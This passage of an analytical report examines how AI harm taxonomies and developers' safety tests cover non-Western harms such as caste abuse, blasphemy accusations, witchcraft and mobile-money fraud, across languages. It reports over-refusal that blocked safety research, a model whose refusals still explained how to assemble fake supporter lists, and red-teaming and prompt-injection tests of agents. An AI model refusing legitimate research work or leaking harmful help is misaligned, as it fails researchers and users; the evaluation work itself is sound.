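A developer could reasonably argue that it needs no separate rule on recruitment. Armed groups use violence, so helping one to recruit usually means facilitating violence, whether or not the group is designated as terrorist. The bans on fraud and trafficking cover recruiters who lie or use force, and the bans on exploiting minors cover those who recruit children. A list of forbidden militias would go out of date whenever one split or changed its name, and a company in San Francisco would have to take sides in dozens of civil wars to write it. A chatbot would also be of little help to most recruiters, who rely on wages, relatives and fear.

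This argument is convincing when recruiters deceive people or target children, because the wrong is in how they treat the recruit. It works less well when an adult freely joins a militia that no government has listed. The link to violence then depends on what the group will have him do, which the recruiter needn't state in the advertisement. A general ban is enough only if someone looks up the group, and both the Model Spec's examples and Microsoft's clause direct attention to organisations that are already notorious.

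Tests of AI models have a similar focus. Tech Against Terrorism, which works with technology companies on terrorist use of their services, listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested some of them on 27 models. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that the models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose, and with 42% when the user claimed to be doing research. A militia's recruiter may not need a cover story, since an appeal for young patriots to defend their villages already sounds respectable.

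## Do the lists of harms have systematic geographic gaps?

Developers and researchers use harm taxonomies, which are lists of harm categories with definitions, to write rules, train filters and build tests. They can't test a model for a harm that no one has written down, so a model can pass every test based on such a list and still write recruitment notices for a militia that the list's compilers had never heard of. All such lists are incomplete, but critics say the omissions mainly affect people outside the West.

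### Who compiles the standard lists

The best-known list made for testing is probably the twelve categories of the *AILuminate* benchmark. Four cover crimes: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation. The other eight are hate, defamation, privacy breaches, intellectual property violations, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, sexual content, and specialised advice on elections, money, health and law. MLCommons, the consortium behind the benchmark, offers the safety test in English, French and Chinese, with more than 24,000 prompts in each language.

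According to the AI Alliance, the list focuses on activities that are usually illegal in most jurisdictions. This is a sensible rule for a test used around the world, and it covers most serious crimes in Nairobi as well as in Chicago. It works less well for abuse that local law permits, such as caste discrimination where no law forbids it.

*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes another filter. It claims that the makers of global benchmarks remove items on which regions disagree because they want agreement. A question about packing an e-cigarette for a trip would tend to drop out, since this is unremarkable in most countries but illegal in Singapore. The paper does not demonstrate that this filtering happens, but it could plausibly exclude any harm that only one region recognises.

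An older list, AIR 2024, draws on eight government policies, including those of the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 company policies, according to Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos's *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025). A list made this way can include only harms that some official or policy team has already thought of. It also goes out of date as policies change. Anthropic's policy, for instance, didn't mention caste in 2024.

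Researchers in other regions often start from the same lists. The Korean benchmark *KSAFE-MM* (2026) uses a taxonomy based partly on AIR 2024, the MLCommons categories and OpenAI's system cards. For Arabic, *SalamahBench* (2026) adopts the MLCommons categories and converts the labels of other datasets into them. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) reports that datasets label harm in at least ten ways that don't match, so such conversions are hard to avoid. But the fit can be poor. *SalamahBench* puts one dataset's category for misinformation that causes material harm under "Specialized Advice", although a rumour that gets someone killed isn't advice. It puts another dataset's misinformation category under "Others".

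### Ten categories for African languages

In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) set out to build a list of harms with African users in mind. They began with the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic and with JailbreakBench, an academic collection of harmful requests. They then met two experts on AI ethics and governance in Africa and drew on the experts' published work.

The result is ten categories: crime and exploitation, hate and discrimination, intellectual property, political and societal manipulation, privacy, sexual exploitation, high-risk advice, violence, systemic risks, and ethical and moral risk. Only the last comes solely from the African material. It covers manipulation and deception that may be legal, which could include a preacher pressuring his congregation into giving him their savings. None of the ten definitions mentions militias, mobile money or elections,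 so the African list's headings look much like the American ones.

Most of the local knowledge is in the test cases. For each category and country, the team had Grok 3, a model from xAI, invent scenarios. In one, criminals pose as the UN refugee agency and collect donations for refugees in Goma, in eastern Congo. Each scenario comes with harmful prompts and legitimate ones, such as how to register a charity in Goma. Native speakers judged at least 98% of the scenarios plausible and authentic in nine of the ten language groups, and about 85% in the tenth, Wolof. The team then machine-translated the prompts into the ten languages, which include Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Zulu, and native speakers corrected the translations.

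The team got its African scenarios from Grok 3, an American model, partly because other models' safeguards sometimes blocked writing about sensitive topics. Over-refusal also hindered this safety research later, when the team tested models as graders and Claude Fable 5 returned no judgement on 71% of the harmful prompts in African languages.

Azime and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the data and report that it performs about as well as models 30 times its size. They mainly compare it with Google's ShieldGemma, whose 9-billion-parameter version had an average F1 score of only 53% on the basic task of telling safe from unsafe prompts in African languages. (The F1 score falls when a classifier misses harmful prompts or flags innocent ones.) The new classifier therefore needs little computing power, but the main model it was compared with performed poorly. Training an existing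 chatbot, Tiny Aya Earth, on the same data raised its F1 score on that task from 75.5% to 86.8%.

These scores come from fairly easy cases. The team asked Grok 3 to write harmful prompts that were "highly dangerous or illegal", and many state their purpose openly. A good score on these prompts is weak evidence of performance on a polite request for the return of a mistaken transfer, or on an insult like "tugeges".

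Sorting prompts into the ten categories was much harder. The best models scored about 59%, and in African languages none scored above 17% on ethical and moral risk or above 33% on systemic risks. Azime and colleagues take this as a reason to consult local people when drawing up categories. The boundaries between categories may also be part of the problem, since each prompt gets only one label and a plan to deceive voters could belong under ethics, politics or crime. Models did only a little better in English, which also suggests that the boundaries are a problem. But human annotators applied the categories consistently, with all three agreeing on 97% of the labels on average after a round of review for the languages where agreement had been low.

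### What students in four cities reported

In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) asked people what they considered harmful. They worked with universities in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and Mangalore and Phagwara in India, deliberately avoiding India's largest cities. More than 500 people, mostly students, looked for failures in text-to-image models. Each university's contract ran for 12 weeks and cost about $120–150 per person.

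Participants first attended workshops on AI safety, where they discussed local symbols that a model might misuse. In Nigeria, some objected to a picture of a cat's eye because people there associate cats with witchcraft. Participants then typed prompts in any language they liked, looked at up to 12 images at a time, and submitted those they found harmful. The resulting dataset, PLACES, has 26,139 pairs of prompts and images.

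The submission form offered standard types of harm, such as stereotypes, hate and sexual content, and an "Other" option with space for a comment. About 15% of submissions included such a comment. Many described breaches of religious rules, such as a Hindu man eating beef in front of a statue of Ganesha. Others concerned local laws (peacocks kept as pets in India) or bad omens (a monitor lizard inside a house). A participant in Ghana objected to a picture of Ga fishermen at sea on a Tuesday, when custom forbids fishing.

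Participants also complained about errors. The models depicted vada pav, an Indian snack, as Western fast food. A request for a surgeon from Ghana's Ewe people produced a white man operating on a sheep.

Most of these failures are insulting and some are absurd, but few involve misuse. A usage policy has no reason to forbid a picture of fishermen, for example. The religious images are different, because someone who wants to start a riot could ask for a picture of pork on a Quran and post it under a neighbour's name. The model could produce the same picture for a student who was only testing it.

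The Nigerian data come closest to covering ethnic incitement. Participants in Kano reported hate and harassment, and attacks on race or ethnicity, more often than those elsewhere. But they added a comment under "Other" in only 0.3% of submissions, too few for Rastogi and colleagues to analyse, possibly because the standard form already had a box for ethnic hatred. The findings from the other three places are also limited, because the participants were young and educated, the training was in English, and a language model first sorted the comments into themes and may have missed some unfamiliar ones.

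### Six harms on three lists

The table shows how three lists apply to six further harms, with two rows for blasphemy. The AILuminate entries are based on the names of its twelve categories.

| Harm | AILuminate | AfriGuard | Anthropic's usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caste abuse | Implied, as hate | Implied, as discrimination | Named |
| Blasphemy accusation made to a crowd | Implied, as violence | Implied, as violence | Implied, as incitement |
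| Blasphemy complaint made to the police | Implied if false, as defamation; otherwise absent | Implied if false, as deception; otherwise absent | Doubtful |
| Witchcraft accusation | Implied, as defamation or violence | Implied, as harassment | Implied if it incites violence |
| Rumour that leads to a lynching | Doubtful unless it urges violence | Implied, as societal manipulation | Implied, as incitement |
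| Loan app that shames borrowers | Implied, as a breach of privacy | Implied, as misuse of personal data | Named |
| Intimate images in honour-based abuse | Implied, as a sex-related crime or breach of privacy | Implied, as sexual exploitation | Implied, as extortion or violence |

AfriGuard's definition of hate mentions racism, sexism and ethnic attacks but not caste. A local list could well have included caste, since Wolof is one of AfriGuard's ten languages and the Wolof have hereditary castes.

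Blasphemy accusations fit the lists worst, because a list based on what is illegal can't easily cover harm done through the law itself. In Pakistan, insulting the Prophet Muhammad can carry a death sentence, and mobs have killed people over mere accusations. A man who gathers a crowd outside the accused's house is inciting violence under any list. But a woman might ask a chatbot to help her write a police complaint accusing a neighbour of blasphemy, either because she believes it or because she wants his land. Her request looks like ordinary legal help, and if violence follows, the state may carry it out.

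*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does name blasphemy laws, in a category called "Legal Landmines". It tests whether a model notices that a user is about to break such a law by accident, which helps a tourist but not the neighbour. The same word on a list can therefore refer to quite different harms.

In parts of Africa and India, people have beaten, banished or killed alleged witches, often old women or children. Witchcraft accusations are easier to classify when they concern a named person. But a pastor who asks for a sermon on how to recognise a child witch names nobody, need not call for violence and may be sincere. His request resembles dangerous medical advice more than hate speech. AfriGuard's category for high-risk advice might cover it, but a reviewer might not think to use it.

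In India, mobs have killed strangers after WhatsApp rumours about child kidnappers. These rumours are usually worded as warnings to parents, and the rumours of an imminent attack that circulate before elections take a similar form. AILuminate has no general category for misinformation, so *SalamahBench* put it under advice or "Others".

Anthropic's policy covers abusive loan apps more specifically than AfriGuard does, so the gaps are not simply a result of Western neglect. Some of these apps copy a borrower's contacts and, when she pays late, tell her relatives and employer that she is a thief. Anthropic bans predatory lending and abusive debt collection, in rules that replaced an earlier one on payday and title loans. AfriGuard covers the practice only through general language on personal data.

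In honour-based abuse, relatives punish someone, usually a woman, for conduct they think has shamed the family. Lists of harms cover the sexual images that abusers use as threats, and Choi and colleagues include deepfake pornography among the harms they test in every country. But even a non-sexual photo of a woman with a man she isn't related to may be enough to put her in danger, and a filter that looks for nudity will miss a fake one.

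### What a test can't find

In September 2026 Madhava Gaikwad, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, offered a general explanation for such omissions in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*. The paper responds to studies in which automated red-teaming found more failures than human red-teaming, at lower cost. Gaikwad accepts these results but disagrees with people who conclude from them that human testers are dispensable, because the studies measure only how thoroughly an attacker searches a predetermined list of harms.

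The people who write a benchmark choose which harms it covers, and at present they work mostly in English and with American or British law in mind. A test built from their list will rarely reveal a harm they left out. Using a program to search the list more thoroughly won't reveal it either, because noticing the omission usually takes familiarity with a place where the harm occurs.

Gaikwad finds the same pattern in two older fields. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by the strength of their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that thieves almost always exploited faulty installations and careless procedures rather than breaking the mathematics. Later, researchers with other kinds of expertise showed that an attacker could recover a secret key by timing a computation or provoking hardware errors. Better mathematical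 attacks would not have revealed these weaknesses.

The US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993. The trials could be sound for the men who took part and still provide little evidence about women. Manufacturers similarly calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen in Black patients nearly three times as often as in white patients, although other researchers had documented the effect of skin colour in 2005.

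The precedents are persuasive about outsiders, but they also show that a field can know about a gap for 15 years without closing it. A missing entry on a list may therefore not be the main obstacle.

Gaikwad says three findings would count against the thesis:

- An automated attacker limited to an English-centred list finds local harms as often as local evaluators do.
- The harms that English benchmarks miss turn out to be spread randomly across languages and countries.
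- Incident reports capture harms in other languages as quickly as harms in English.

As a first check on randomness, Gaikwad ran a small experiment with 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, an English benchmark, and machine translations of them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, answered them all, and a second model marked the answers safe or unsafe. It marked none of the 75 English answers unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 answers to translated requests (9.3%). If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 800 tries.

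That calculation treats the 375 prompts as independent, though they are the same 75 requests repeated five times. No Yoruba speaker checked the answers marked unsafe in Yoruba, and translation errors may have changed the meaning of some prompts. Gaikwad acknowledges most of these limits and calls the result an existence proof.

A more basic problem is that every request came from the English list. The experiment shows that a model may refuse a listed harm in English and assist with it in Swahili, but it can't show that the list lacks a harm, which is the point in dispute. The language problem also seems to depend heavily on the model. In AfriGuard's tests, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76% for handling risk in English and 32% in African languages, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 99% and 97%, though another OpenAI model graded those answers.

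Two of the projects above also show that a program can find local harms if someone tells it to look in a particular country. Choi and colleagues had a language model search the web for harms specific to each of ten countries. A second model screened the suggestions, and two native speakers chose among them. One result was fraud involving *jeonse*, a Korean system in which tenants pay a large deposit instead of monthly rent. Grok 3 likewise produced African scenarios that local people mostly found authentic. In both projects, however, people set the broad categories beforehand and checked the results. Gaikwad is right about a program confined to an English list, but developers don't need to confine it to one.

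A developer could also correct its list after release, as reports of harm come in. Gaikwad agrees that this helps but doubts that it reaches everyone, because incident databases rely mostly on English-language news. A widow accused of witchcraft and driven from her village is unlikely to appear in them, and even if she does, people may not know that a chatbot wrote the sermon against her.

### What the omissions have in common

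Choi and colleagues' results only partly support the idea that models cope best with Western harms, which we would expect if the lists simply favoured the West. They tested ten leading models with disguised harmful requests for ten countries, half of them on country-specific subjects. The models gave unsafe answers to 34.5% of the American requests, the lowest rate of the ten countries. But the rate was higher for Spain (48.3%), Germany (43.9%) and France (43.6%) than for India (42.2%), Türkiye (39.1%) or Indonesia (38.7%).

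A second test measured how often models noticed a local taboo or law hidden in an everyday request. They noticed it in 69.5% of cases for the United States, 52.9% for Indonesia, 46.1% for France and 37.7% for India. The requests differ by country, and some sets may be harder than others. Still, the clearest divide is between the United States and the other countries.

Wealth doesn't explain the pattern either. The highest rates of unsafe answers were in the United Arab Emirates (57.0%) and South Korea (52.8%), both rich countries. *Jeonse* (rental deposit) fraud can cost a Korean family its savings, and a tester who translated American scams into Korean would miss it.

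Language affects whether a model recognises a harm more than whether the harm is on the list. Someone can write a blasphemy complaint or abuse a Dalit in perfect English. Choi and colleagues used one language per country, so their results can't separate the two effects.

Some harms are missing from the lists because they are new concerns. Allaham and colleagues collected English-language news about AI published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model extracted 47,731 negative effects, and two of the researchers compared a sample of 1,060 with AIR 2024. They found 16 categories of risk that the list lacked, including over-reliance on AI, environmental damage, harm to journalism and authoritarian use. Several of these are recent concerns, and none is specific to one region. The ranking of risks by news coverage was also similar across regions. Risks to society,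 such as lost jobs and political deception, were the most covered in every region, from 43.0% of articles in the Middle East to 55.6% in Africa.

This is some evidence that the standard lists miss general harms as well as local ones, but it is weak evidence that local gaps don't exist. The study covered no outlets in Latin America and nothing in Hausa, Hindi or Arabic, and it counted only harms that journalists had connected with AI. Allaham and colleagues also suggest that English-language media may resemble one another. Novelty can't explain why the lists neglect caste and witchcraft, which are centuries older than the harms the lists name.

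Whether a harm resembles something the compilers already know predicts its inclusion better than geography does. Loan-app abuse resembles payday lending, which Anthropic's policy names. Blasphemy complaints have no close American counterpart, and the lists barely cover them. The omissions are systematic in that sense, and they overlap with geography because compilers work in few places. But the lists also omit harms to Korean tenants, and they cover harms to some of the poorest borrowers in Kenya.

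Defenders of the standard lists can reply that broad categories are meant to cover local cases, and the table of six harms largely supports them. Findings from Parrish and colleagues, who had teams in six Asian countries and territories write prompts about local hazards, also support them. Most of the prompts fell under hate speech, non-violent crimes or "Other", and AILuminate already has the first two categories. Adding a thirteenth category for witchcraft would probably make little difference.

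A benchmark tests for a category of harm only through the test cases written for it. MLCommons could write thousands of prompts about hate without including one about a Dalit, a Luo or someone accused of witchcraft, and readers couldn't tell from a model's score for hate that those prompts were missing. In Bangladesh, Parrish and colleagues found that hate speech often depended on dialect and nuances of language. Only someone who speaks Bengali could write prompts that test for it.

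## What do developers test before release, and in which languages?

Anthropic reports how Claude responds to harmful requests in seven languages, which don't include Bengali, a language with well over 200 million native speakers. Developers publish such results in increasingly long system cards. The one for Claude Fable 5.1 has more than 200 pages, mostly about weapons, hacking, the model's own conduct and its abilities, with 18 pages on ordinary harmful requests, users' wellbeing and bias.

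### Sixteen policy areas in seven languages

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. According to their *System Card* (1 September 2026), Anthropic sent the model single harmful requests in 16 areas of its usage policy and measured how often the answers gave no help with the harm. It also sent harmless requests on the same sensitive subjects to measure over-refusal. In the Claude app, Fable 5.1 responded safely to 99.53% of the harmful requests and refused 0.34% of the harmless ones. Its successor, Fable 5.2, came out in November with a card that has chapters on the same subjects, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

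The table compares Anthropic's September tests with those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later.

| Test | Harms covered | Languages | Translated or localised prompts | Scores by language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: single requests | 16 policy areas, including illegal drugs and targeted violence | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Russian | Not stated | No |
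| Claude: long conversations | Influence operations, violent extremism, surveillance, child safety and others | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| Claude: elections | Breaches of the election rules | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| GPT-6 Astra: difficult conversations | Several categories, including self-harm and violence | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| GPT-6 Astra: tasks in which the model takes actions | Fraud, planning of violent attacks and others | Not stated | Not stated | No |

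Anthropic combines all seven languages and all 16 areas into one score, which can hide poor results in a single area and language. If each of the 112 combinations had the same number of prompts, each would make up less than 1% of the test. Fable 5.1 could then fail half of its Hindi prompts on hate speech, pass everything else, and still score above 99.5%. There is no sign that this happened, but the published score wouldn't show it if it had.

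Anthropic's choice of languages is also odd. Arabic is useful in Sudan and Yemen, French in Mali, and English in Kenya and Nigeria, but the list has no language native to sub-Saharan Africa. It also leaves out Urdu, Indonesian and Malay. Nearly all of Latin America is missing because the list has neither Spanish nor Portuguese, and a lack of text or users can't explain their absence. Anthropic gives no reason for its choice, but it may have wanted a variety of scripts, since the seven languages use six.

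Anthropic uses broader tests to measure ability. The same card reports results on GMMLU, a set of exam questions available in 42 languages, including Swahili and Amharic, and on MILU, which tests Indian languages.

The company tests for bias with BBQ, a 2021 benchmark about stereotypes common in the United States. Some of its questions don't give enough information to answer, so a model that picks the old man as the forgetful one has relied on a stereotype. Mythos 5.1 got all of these questions right. BBQ covers race, religion and nationality but not caste, so a perfect score doesn't show whether the model would help a landlord in India use surnames to sort tenants by caste.

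Some tests cover harms that are more common outside the West. Anthropic's child-safety reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 argued effectively against attempts to defend child marriage and acknowledged the practice's underlying causes. A tester who thought only of American cases might have left child marriage out.

The results also depend on whether the model receives the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app. Without them, the rate of safe answers fell from 99.53% to 94.67%, so the model failed about eleven times as often. Many of these failures concerned illegal drugs, and Anthropic grades strictly, counting as failures some answers that discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail. A business in Lagos that builds on Claude still starts from the lower rate unless it writes good instructions of its own. Anthropic's filters and monitoring, which these tests leave out, should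 catch some of the remaining failures.

### Who plays the villain?

Some misuse only becomes visible over a whole conversation. To test for it, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's character, aims and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays that user. A new test set on influence operations has 16 scenarios, with ten conversations for each. The scenarios include creating networks of fictitious citizens, adapting a state's propaganda for new audiences, and profiling dissidents. Helping with even part of a harmful plan counts as a failure.

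This set resembles the Kenyan operation much more than a single request for propaganda would. In one test, Mythos 5.1 helped with the legitimate messages for a social-media campaign but declined to write the coordinated posting schedule and false account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. It did worse than its predecessor on surveillance and violent extremism. When a user presented a request as an academic or historical exercise, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist.

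The method produces many conversations with little effort, but the simulated user can use only the local knowledge that experts put into the description or Opus 4.6 already has. If neither includes the history of the word "tugeges", the simulated Kenyan politician won't use the word. The test will then show only how Claude handles a politician whose insults it already understands.

OpenAI builds its main tests from real conversations in which its earlier models gave less than ideal answers, because those models had come close to perfect scores on an older set. OpenAI warns that the error rates therefore don't represent ordinary use. For self-harm and violence, it also uses conversations in which no single message reveals the danger.

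This approach is attractive for finding harms outside the West because a real user in Addis Ababa will ask things that a tester in San Francisco would never think of. But a bad answer enters the test set only if a person or program first recognises it as bad. An answer that helped polish a coded insult in Amharic may look like routine editing. OpenAI also has less traffic to search in languages that few of its users speak. Its tests can therefore miss the same kinds of harm that the systems selecting the cases missed.

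Google publishes less about its tests than Anthropic does. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz complained that Google's overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro often mentioned a test without giving the results. He found several instances of the same omission in Anthropic's much longer system card.

### Six hundred prompts about elections

Anthropic's most detailed account of a test on one kind of misuse is *An update on our election safeguards*, published in April 2026. The company tested its models on 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to produce election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or all but one.

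Anthropic also simulated influence operations in multi-turn conversations, where Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. In a separate test, the models had to plan and run a whole campaign by themselves. With their training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without them, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, an unusually capable model, completed more than half.

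Newer models do about as well. In September, Mythos 5.1 declined 299 of the 300 harmful requests without the app's instructions and all 300 with them, and it refused none of the legitimate ones. In long conversations about elections, it responded appropriately 90% of the time without the app's instructions and 88% with them, with margins of error of five or six points. When one user kept asking for a list of supporters with invented identities, the model kept refusing, but its refusals described how someone could put such a list together.

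Four earlier Claude models also scored 100% on harmful single requests, so the test no longer shows differences between good models. The long conversations are more informative because models still fail about one in ten.

Anthropic doesn't say which countries or languages the 600 prompts cover. It based them on how people talk to Claude about elections, so they probably reflect conversations in countries with many Claude users more than in countries with few.

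The rest of Anthropic's published election work centres on the United States. Anthropic checked whether Claude would search the web when users asked about elections around the world, but it gives figures only for the US midterms. It wrote more than 200 questions about them, each in three versions. Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 searched 95% of the time. In the Claude app, Americans who asked how to register or where to vote would see a banner linking to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter resource. Brazil is the only other country for which Anthropic announced a banner, for elections later in the year, though it said it would look to add more countries. Portuguese isn't among the seven languages in its tests of harmful requests.

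### What a perfect score can prove

A perfect score on 300 requests is good evidence about similar requests. If a model passes all *n* requests in a random sample, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a model passes all 300 requests in a test, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%. But that limit applies only to the kind of request in the sample. If 30 of the 300 requests concerned Kenya, the limit for Kenyan requests would be almost 10%. With three Kenyan requests it would be 63%, and with none it would be 100%, because the test would contain no direct evidence about Kenya.

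A model doesn't learn about each country from scratch. If Claude refuses to write a false notice about a polling station in Ohio, it will very probably refuse to write one about a station in Kisumu, since the two requests differ only in the place name. A tester would learn little from repeating the request for every county.

The inference is much weaker for harms that look different. A rumour that the neighbours are preparing an attack doesn't resemble a false polling notice and may not resemble anything else in a test of election rules. A joke about another community's voters may look like ordinary campaign material, which Anthropic's test rewards Claude for writing. A model could therefore earn a perfect score partly by helping with anything that looks like normal politics, and the same tendency would lead it to help with coded incitement.

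The most useful extra prompts would be ones where local knowledge changes the right answer. A hundred translated requests for fake ballots would add much less than ten pairs of messages in which the same insult is a joke in one and ethnic abuse in the other.

### What the catastrophic-risk frameworks track

The developers' frameworks for catastrophic risk barely cover these harms. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, also tracked persuasion, but the company removed that category in April 2025 and left persuasion to its other rules.

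Other developers do track manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists it alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI research, and describes a more tentative approach to models that pursue their own goals. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research and misaligned models. Anthropic also has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it applied to Mythos 5.1 in September. None of these lists has a category for fraud or communal violence.

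Anthropic's test for manipulation is closer to ordinary politics than the word "catastrophic" suggests. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an online summary of the version used for Mythos Preview, describes a simulated social-media platform with moderators and opponents who push back. One of its two scenarios is a campaign to keep people from voting. Anthropic runs the test on a version of the model trained only to be helpful, to find out what the model could do without safeguards.

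The equivalent version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for the second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models now score near the top of the test and because the people they try to persuade are simulated. The use of simulated people matters a good deal for ethnic incitement because, in Benesch's framework for dangerous speech, the danger depends partly on what an audience fears and has lived through. Simulated people have not had experiences such as losing relatives after an election.

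Even a better test of this kind would measure whether a model gives manipulators a new and powerful ability, which is a different question from the one a usage policy addresses. The man who wrote false news for Bangladeshi livestreams needed only a lot of fluent Bengali, which models could produce long before they could run a campaign alone, and fraud by polite text message requires even less.

### The developers' case

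Developers can defend the narrow range of languages by arguing that safety training carries over from one language to another. A model that has learned in English not to help forge ballots can apply what it learned about forgery and ballots to a request in Hindi. If so, testing a few very different languages should be enough to detect a general failure, and Anthropic's seven languages in six scripts would be a sensible sample.

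The cards offer some support for this. *Section 8*, from the same online summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports minimal differences between the seven languages and an overall safe-answer rate of 97.84%. The subject of the request mattered much more than the language. Mythos Preview failed on more than a quarter of the harmful requests about illegal drugs, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed on fewer than one in twenty. Outside tests also suggest that the best models keep much of their caution in African languages, although small models can do far worse.

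But all seven languages have plenty of text for a model to learn from, so Anthropic's figures are weak evidence about Wolof or Tigrinya. Anthropic also notes that Claude's output quality varies by language. A refusal to insult an ethnic group can carry over from English to Kikuyu only if the model has learned to recognise the Kikuyu insult. And if Anthropic translated the same requests into all seven languages, equal scores would show that Claude treats translations alike, not that it recognises harms specific to Hindi or Arabic speakers. Carry-over is therefore a good reason to spend less on translating standard requests, but not to leave out local cases.

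Another defence is that developers do more regional testing than they publish, which is surely true to some extent. Anthropic hasn't released its web-search results for elections outside the United States, and it must have separate results for the seven languages covered by its single score. Developers also have good reason to keep some details private, because a list of prompts that get past a model's safeguards would help people misuse it.

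That reason applies much less to the names of the languages and countries tested. A scammer could use scores for each language to find where a model is weakest, but he could also find that out in an afternoon by trying a few requests. A customer choosing a model for a service in Hausa can't rely on results she can't see. Unpublished tests may well make Claude or ChatGPT safer in Nigeria, but outsiders have no grounds to count them as coverage.

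Severity is a stronger argument for testing cyber and weapons risks first, and a company with a limited number of skilled testers should probably do so. OpenAI judges that GPT-6 Astra has reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its framework, which means it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic had one outside firm spend about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards with more than 6,500 requests, while another sent over 6,700 prompts. The extra safeguards on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page also concern cybersecurity and biology.

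But the developers already test for many things besides catastrophes. The September card has a section on disordered eating and a test of political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of prompts. Both are worthwhile, and eating disorders kill people. But a company that has time to check whether Claude tells humorous stories for both sides of a political argument can't say that testing for bioweapons left it no time to test for mobile-money fraud. In its app, Anthropic instructs Claude to refer users to the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, an American charity, so a teenager's mother in Nairobi would need a different number.

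## How do models do in independent tests built for other regions?

Researchers outside the AI companies have tested models in many languages that developers' published results leave out, such as Swahili, Odia, Telugu and Hausa. The best models now refuse most plain requests for harmful help in the languages tested. There are still large gaps on harder tests, but a low score can have several causes, and few tests are able to distinguish between them. Most of this work concerns Africa, South and Southeast Asia and the Arab world, so the results may not hold for Latin America.

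### Plain requests seldom work any more

In one Swahili test in 2023, a model gave unsafe answers to about 83% of the harmful prompts. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* reports that when researchers tested newer commercial models in 2026, simply translating a request had largely stopped working as a way to get unsafe answers. Models are still weaker in longer conversations.

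Results from the Arab world are similar. In *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026), seven models each answered 500 harmful prompts in Arabic dialects, and 0.2% to 4.6% of each model's answers were unsafe. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, gave 23 unsafe answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-plus gave four between them. However, another model graded the answers and agreed with a human on only 77.7% of a sample of 242, so the true rates could be noticeably higher.

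Grading errors can also make models look worse than they are. An earlier Arabic test found that models were significantly less safe in Arabic than in English. It used about 5,800 prompts, including some 3,100 that 22 native speakers wrote about risks in the Arab world. *Jais 2* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic models, says that when people checked a random sample of answers, many that the automated grader had marked unsafe were safe.

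Deliberate attempts to get past safeguards succeed more often than plain requests. *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (Abed, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 801 prompts of this kind. People wrote all the prompts and graded the answers. Most of the models failed on about half of the unsafe prompts, but these were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The prompts were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and *SalamahBench* found that a model's safety can differ between varieties of Arabic.

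### Agents, fraud and M-Pesa

Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent plans and uses tools, so it might send a scam message as well as write it. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government institutes from nine jurisdictions, including Singapore, Japan and Kenya, tested two agents on fraud and on leaks of private information. The tests had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. All the tools were simulated, so no real money could move.

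Kenya's institute handled the Swahili part and wrote ten of the fraud tasks. Some of these mention Safaricom and M-Pesa, which the Hindi translators replaced with Airtel and Airtel Money, so at least one safety test includes mobile money. But the report gives no separate score for the Kenyan tasks, and the other fraud tasks came from existing English benchmarks. One of those tasks is to invent an identity and apply for an American social security number, which would be of little use for fraud in Kenya.

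An agent passed a harmful task by refusing it outright. It passed a harmless one by completing it safely or asking for information it needed. In a third kind of task, a file or web page contained an attacker's hidden instructions, and the agent had to do its job without obeying them.

| Share of tasks passed | Larger closed model | Smaller open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, English | 60% | 24% |
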